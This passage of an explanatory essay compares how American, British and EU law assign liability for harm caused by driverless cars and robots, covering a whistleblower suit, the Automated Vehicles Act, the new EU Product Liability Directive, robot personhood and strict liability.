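Gruendel's lawsuit may not settle which account is true, because he is suing for retaliation and wrongful dismissal, not for an injury. California's main whistleblower statute protects an employee who reasonably believed he was reporting a breach of the law, even if he was mistaken. If Gruendel shows that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, Figure must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. The jury could therefore find for either side whether or not the robot was safe. *Engineer says he was fired after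 warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that his lawyer, Robert Ottinger, called the case one of the first lawsuits about humanoid safety.

The warnings could matter more in a later injury case. If a Figure robot injured somebody in California, the victim could use Gruendel's messages as evidence that the company had foreseen the danger. The messages could also support a claim for punitive damages, which in California require proof that the company consciously disregarded people's safety and that an officer, director or senior manager was involved. A message to the chief executive would be useful evidence of both. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto car, partly because managers knew the car had done poorly in crash tests.

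Figure would have a defense if it had since fixed the problem. In October 2025, the month before Gruendel sued, it introduced Figure 03, whose softer coverings lengthen the stopping distance in a collision. His tests were on the older model, so someone injured by Figure 03 would have to show that the danger remained.

The law also gives managers a reason to prefer that nobody writes a warning down, because a written warning can later cost the company millions. Gruendel alleges that Adcock and Figure's chief engineer disliked written product requirements, though he does not appear to say that they wanted to avoid evidence. Protecting whistleblowers only partly solves this problem, because it helps an engineer after a dismissal but not colleagues who decide to keep quiet. Requiring every maker to keep a written risk assessment would work better, because a company with no record of the danger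 would then have broken a rule and would gain less from not having asked about it.

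## British and European laws on who answers for an automated machine

American courts mostly judged the earlier cases under laws written for human drivers, employers and ordinary products. Britain and the European Union have since passed laws with autonomous machines in mind. Under the British law, a company must accept responsibility for a driverless car before the car goes on the road, and an insurer pays anyone the car injures. The European law covers robots of every kind and helps victims prove that a product was defective. Neither law was in full operation in early December 2026.

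### As safe as a careful driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister may authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The minister judges this for particular places and conditions, so might authorise a car for motorways in daylight but not for city streets in snow.

Ministers will define what counts as safe in a statement of safety principles. They must write it so that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads become safer overall. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before a minister can authorise any car.

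This is a higher standard than the average driver, with whom Waymo usually compares its cars. It is close to what British law already expects of humans, since driving less well than a competent and careful driver is an offence. But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver would have 64% fewer than careful drivers (1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.5) if careful drivers had half as many as average, and 80% more if they had a tenth as many.

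The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, which partly addresses faults that a good average safety record can hide, such as passing stopped school buses.

### The companies that answer for the driving

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps meeting the test. The company, which will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer, must have a good reputation and sound finances. If a car travels with nobody in a position to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

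In Austin, a remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. Under British law, the operator would have had to explain the worker's answer, and the self-driving entity would have had to explain why one wrong answer was enough to move the car.

If a car commits a single traffic offence or stops meeting the test, the minister can restrict, suspend or withdraw its authorisation, and can also suspend it on suspicion while investigating. These powers are a much stronger threat than a $300 ticket, and they allow narrow measures, such as keeping cars away from schools at drop-off time until the company has fixed a fault.

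The Act also makes it a crime in some circumstances to withhold or falsify safety information, the problem that led to Cruise losing its permit. Ministers can require each company to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for the information it gives them. Naming one person in advance reduces the problem of many hands, though that person could become a moral crumple zone if they lack the authority to get answers from engineers.

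### What the person inside is excused from

The Act calls someone a "user-in-charge" if they are in a position to drive but the car is driving itself. They commit no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. If the car signals them to take over, they have a set period to do so, and their immunity generally ends when that period ends. If they fail to respond, the car must still handle the situation safely, and they are not guilty of an offence that results from its failure to do so.

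In other respects they are still the driver. They must be sober and qualified, for example, and can be guilty of leaving the car parked illegally. They also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it has no authorisation for. In court, they must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so the car's records matter to them as well as to any victim.

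Neither Rafaela Vasquez nor George McGee would have qualified for this immunity, because a car does not travel "autonomously" under the Act if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene. That was Vasquez's job in Tempe and McGee's duty in Key Largo. It is fair to excuse only people who were entitled to look away, but this leaves British safety drivers as exposed to prosecution as Vasquez was.

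A passenger in a car with no user-in-charge has no driving duties. Using such a car without a licensed operator would be an offence with a maximum sentence of two years, or life if the car killed someone.

### The insurer pays first

Under the 2024 Act, the self-driving entity is responsible mainly to the government. Victims get compensation under Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective.

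The person in the driver's seat can claim too, whereas under ordinary insurance a driver who crashes alone usually has nobody to claim against. If the law allows a vehicle to go uninsured, as it does for some public bodies, the owner pays instead of an insurer.

A court can reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains. The insurer can then claim against anyone else liable under ordinary law. Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) mentions vehicle and software manufacturers as the likely targets. An insurer may refuse to pay a policyholder who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, but it must still pay a pedestrian the car hit.

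This order makes sense because an insurer can afford a long technical dispute and an injured person usually cannot. Dillon Angulo, for example, is still waiting for Tesla's appeal to end. An insurer also sees many crashes, so it may notice a pattern that no single victim could.

The second claim, by the insurer against the manufacturer, is the weak point. The insurer must rely on negligence or the Consumer Protection Act 1987, with the same difficulties of proof that a victim would have had. If the claim fails, the insurer spreads the cost across its customers' premiums, and the manufacturer pays nothing directly.

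### What is in force in Britain

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first | In force since April 2021, but only for vehicles on a minister's list |
| Offences of tampering with self-driving software and fitting unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated taxi and bus services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on marketing driver assistance as self-driving | Start on 7 January 2027 |
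| Statement of safety principles | Draft; consultation closed on 9 September 2026 |
| Authorisation, self-driving entities, operator licences and the occupant's immunity | Apparently not yet in force |

Most of these dates come from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government expects to fully implement the Act in late 2027. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft safety principles on matters such as anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. The permit scheme started without its civil penalties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

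The list that the insurance rule depends on was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. Anyone hit by an unlisted driverless taxi would have to claim under negligence or ordinary product liability, so the liability gap that Burton and colleagues described would remain. The rule also applies only to cars that nobody needs to monitor, so it would not cover a test car with a safety driver.

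The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that several companies hoped to start autonomous passenger services in London by the end of the year, which could make it the first European city with fully driverless services. The national government grants the permit, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. San Francisco had no such veto over Cruise. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets.

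The marketing rules reserve words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" for vehicles that a minister has listed or authorised. "Autopilot" is not reserved, but a separate offence covers any commercial message likely to make people think that an unauthorised car can drive itself.

### Europe treats software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products in general, so it covers warehouse robots and humanoids, which neither British Act does. It replaces the 1985 directive that Britain put into law through the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The new rules apply to products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May changed the date from 9 December). Older robots stay under the old rules, though a later update that substantially changes one may count as creating a new product.

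As before, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The main change is that software is now clearly a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server. A company that writes a robot's driving software is therefore a manufacturer, and a victim can sue it as well as the company that built the robot. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. In Michigan, treating an assembly line's software as a product subjected William Holbrook's claim to a cap on damages, but under the directive EU countries cannot cap what a manufacturer owes.

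Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes.

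On that view, the parents in Matthias's example of the galloping robot dog could claim compensation from the manufacturer. The directive determines only who pays, so it leaves the responsibility gap unchanged.

Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. A carmaker could not defeat a claim simply by pointing to a manual that told the driver to watch the road.

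A manufacturer also owes a victim the full amount even if a third person helped to cause the harm. If this rule had applied to the Key Largo crash, Tesla would have owed the victims' whole loss of $129 million, not 33% of it, and would have had to recover McGee's share from him. European courts would almost certainly have valued the loss much lower and would not have added the punitive damages that an American jury can award.

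### Faults that arrive after the sale

Under the new directive from the European Parliament and Council, manufacturers can no longer avoid liability by proving that a defect arose after the sale if software, an update or a missing safety update within their control caused it. A manufacturer that can still send updates to a robot counts as controlling it. The directive also covers machine learning, so it treats a robot that becomes dangerous by learning like one that receives a bad update.

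The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm if it leaves a dangerous security hole open. If it supplied a fix and the owner never installed it, the manufacturer is not liable for harm the fix would have prevented.

### How the directive helps victims prove a defect

Under the directive, a victim who shows their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is several gigabytes of raw sensor data.

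The victim still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but in some situations the court must presume part of the case.

| What the victim establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect |
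| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Of these presumptions, the last is most clearly meant for robots that run on neural networks. Victims do not have to explain how the AI works, or even why its workings make their case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of the presumptions with evidence.

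### A defect that nobody could have discovered

The directive keeps the defence for defects that could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, regardless of what the manufacturer's own engineers knew. The relevant period now includes the whole time the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that can still update a robot cannot rely only on what people knew when the robot was sold.

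Supporters of this defence argue that making companies pay for unknowable risks cannot make them more careful. Critics reply that the victim could not have known about the risk either, and the company at least earned money from the product. Countries are allowed to remove the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Whether a person injured by a robot receives compensation could therefore depend on which country's law applies.

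### Three countries out of 27

Each EU country has until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into its own law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted only three that had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the number has probably risen since. As of 4 December, the Austrian government had consulted on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

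A country's delay in putting a directive into national law matters because directives bind governments, not companies. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A victim who loses because of the delay may be able to claim compensation from the state.

CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must apply the directive too. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the 1987 Act. The Law Commission, an official body that advises on reforming English law, began reviewing that Act in 2025.

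### A van, an update and a cyclist

In an invented example, a courier firm buys a driverless van in 2027. The manufacturer updates the van's software one night, and the next morning the van turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg. Her lost earnings and care come to 80,000 pounds or euros. The logs show that the software detected her and turned the van anyway, and the engineers cannot explain why.

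If this happens in Leeds and a minister has listed or authorised the van, the cyclist claims from the van's insurer. She has to prove that the van caused the accident while driving itself, and how much she lost, but nobody has to explain why it turned. If she had ridden through a red light and the court put a quarter of the fault on her, she would receive £60,000.

The insurer may struggle to get its money back. It can argue that a van is plainly defective if it turns into a cyclist it has detected, but under the 1987 Act the manufacturer can reply that the van was sound when it left the factory. The insurer could instead claim that the manufacturer tested the update carelessly, but it would have to prove this when nobody understands why the van failed.

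In an EU country, the cyclist may have an easier option than claiming under the directive. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable without proof of carelessness, and a French law of 1985 gives injured cyclists similar protection. The directive does not change such rules. Where none exists, or if she wants to claim against the manufacturer, she has to show a defect.

If an automated van hits a cyclist and its logs show that it turned into her after detecting her, the logs may be enough to establish a defect, because this looks like an obvious malfunction. If the court disagrees, she can argue that a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove. Suppose the manufacturer's records show that its vans have hit cyclists four times as often since an update as before. Then about 1 − 1/4 = 75% of the recent collisions would not have happened without the update, so it probably caused hers.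 If the rate had risen by only half, the share would be 1 − 1/1.5 = 33%, and she would need better evidence.

The manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying that the update came after the sale. It might argue that the fault was undiscoverable, but if simulated turns would have shown the van hitting cyclists, the fault was discoverable, even if the engineers still could not explain it. The defence would be stronger if the fault appeared only under a combination of light, road markings and clothing that no known method of testing would have found.

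| | Britain, 2018 Act | EU, new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist | The van's insurer | The manufacturer of the van or of its software |
| What she must prove | That the van, driving itself, caused the accident, and her losses | A defect, its link to the accident and her losses, with help from presumptions |
| How she could still fail | The van is not listed or authorised, or a person was driving or monitoring it | Weak signs of a defect, an undiscoverable defect, or an older van still under the old rules |
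| Who bears a loss that nobody can explain | The insurer and its customers | The manufacturer if the court presumes a defect, otherwise the cyclist |

The British rule is better for this cyclist only because a vehicle hit her. If a humanoid robot had fallen on her in a shop, she would be better off in the EU. Under the directive, she would generally have to sue within three years of learning about the harm, the defect and who was liable, and within ten years of the product's sale.

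### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The new directive does not help the cyclist if the courier firm was at fault, for example because it sent the van out with a dirty sensor. A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to set common rules for claims based on fault. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) describes it as covering disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof. In some cases a court would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did.

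The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The Commission also thought governments and the Parliament were unlikely to agree on the proposal.

Without the proposed AI Liability Directive, someone who sues a careless user or operator must rely on national rules of evidence. A business whose property is damaged by a robot must do the same, because only individuals can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive. That directive also doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses.

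The law is also unclear about machines that a company is still testing. Uber, for example, had not sold the car that killed Elaine Herzberg. A European court might decide that a company "puts into service" a test car it built for its own use, but the directive does not mention testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that AI systems that caused harm during companies' experiments have renewed the debate about liability.

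The European Parliament was still divided in October 2026. According to Stanciuc, Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, and the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the earlier proposal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. That is a weak answer for an injured person, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not compensate victims. But the withdrawn proposal would only have made fault easier to prove, so it would not have helped where nobody was at fault.

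### Should a robot be a legal person?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

Legal personhood for robots has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons without having minds. A company can own money, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. If a robot could do the same, a victim would always have a defendant and would not need to work out which supplier caused the fault. Burton and colleagues use part of this idea in their proposal to treat a machine as if it were a person, but they would make the user pay.

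The main difficulty with making a robot a legal person is that it has no money unless someone gives it some. If its owner puts €50,000 into its account and it causes an injury that calls for €600,000 in compensation, the victim is €550,000 short. A law could require the owner to insure the robot for more, but then the insurance protects the victim and legal personhood adds very little.

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that legal personhood could also let people use robots as liability shields. A manufacturer might put its riskiest software into robots with almost no money, much as some businesses put risky work into companies with few assets. A judgment against a robot also does not make it more careful, whereas the threat of one can influence a manager.

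In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the European Parliament's proposal to give robots legal personhood. The following year, an expert group advising the European Commission concluded that personhood was unnecessary because the law could hold existing people and companies responsible for harm a robot causes. The Parliament dropped the idea in 2020. The Commission's advisers were right about compensation, since Britain's insurance rule gives victims a defendant who can pay, without changing the car's legal status.

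### What strict liability does to safety

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that negligence law can lead companies to take the right precautions but still do too much of a dangerous activity.

Suppose a driverless van causes €500 of harm a year that no affordable precaution would prevent, and earns its owner €400 a year more than a cargo bike would. Under negligence, a careful owner pays for none of that harm, so the owner uses the van and society loses €100 a year. Under strict liability, the owner would pay the €500 and choose the bike.

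Strict liability also helps when courts know less than engineers. A judge can see that a van lacks a standard sensor, but not that six more months of research would have produced a better one. A company that must pay for every injury has a reason to do that research, even if no court would have blamed it for not doing so. This advantage is large for machines whose failures nobody can explain.

British and European law both reduce compensation for victims who were at fault. If victims received full compensation however they behaved, some might take less care, though fear of injury is usually a stronger incentive than money.

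Opponents argue that strict liability can keep useful robots off the market. The risk is greatest when the law is stricter with robots than with the people they replace. Suppose a human-driven van causes €1,500 of harm a year, but its owner pays only €1,000 because negligence can't be proved for the rest. A driverless van that causes €1,200 of harm is safer, but if its owner is liable for all of it, they pay €200 more a year. If the driverless van caused only €500 of harm, its owner would pay €500 less than the owner of the human-driven van, even under strict liability. The objection is therefore strongest for robots that are only slightly safer than people. Applying strict liability to human drivers as well would remove the distortion.

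Evidence from other industries on how liability affects innovation is mixed. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) found that American manufacturers with moderate liability costs spent more on research, while those with very high costs spent less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) found that inventors patented far fewer new medical implants after lawsuits frightened the suppliers of the plastics used in them. The suppliers earned little from implants and faced huge claims, so it made sense for them to stop supplying implant makers. Companies that supply a cheap component or a small piece of software to many robot makers could be in the same position. The new European directive partly protects them by letting a small software company agree with the robot's manufacturer that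 the manufacturer will not seek to recover compensation from it.

Insurance makes large, unpredictable claims easier to bear by turning them into a regular cost. It also encourages safety if insurers charge more for models that crash more. But early premiums for new robots are partly guesses, and an insurer that charges the same premium for every robot gives buyers no reason to choose a safer one.

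### Leaving the manufacturer with the rest

In *Liability for Robots II* (2022), Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi proposed a compromise they call manufacturer residual liability. Operators and victims would pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer would pay for all others. This would give operators a reason to maintain and supervise their robots, victims a reason to take care around them, and manufacturers a reason to invest in safety research. Safer robots would also become cheaper relative to dangerous ones, because each robot's price would include the damages its manufacturer expects to pay.

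The van's manufacturer would pay the cyclist in full, because nobody was careless and the turn is unexplained. She would not have to show that a defect was likely. The rule therefore closes the part of the liability gap that the European directive leaves open.

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that once highly automated vehicles are common enough, manufacturers should be responsible for all injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, whether or not there was a defect. This would be simpler than inquiring into defects, but it would give owners less reason to keep their vehicles' sensors clean.

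Residual liability has a weakness in cases like Key Largo, where a person and a machine both contributed to the harm. McGee was clearly negligent, so under a strict version of the rule he would owe everything and Tesla nothing, despite the 23 lockouts Tesla had recorded. That would give manufacturers more financial reason to keep a human formally in charge. The European rule avoids this incentive because the manufacturer of a defective product owes an injured bystander the full amount even if the driver was also careless.
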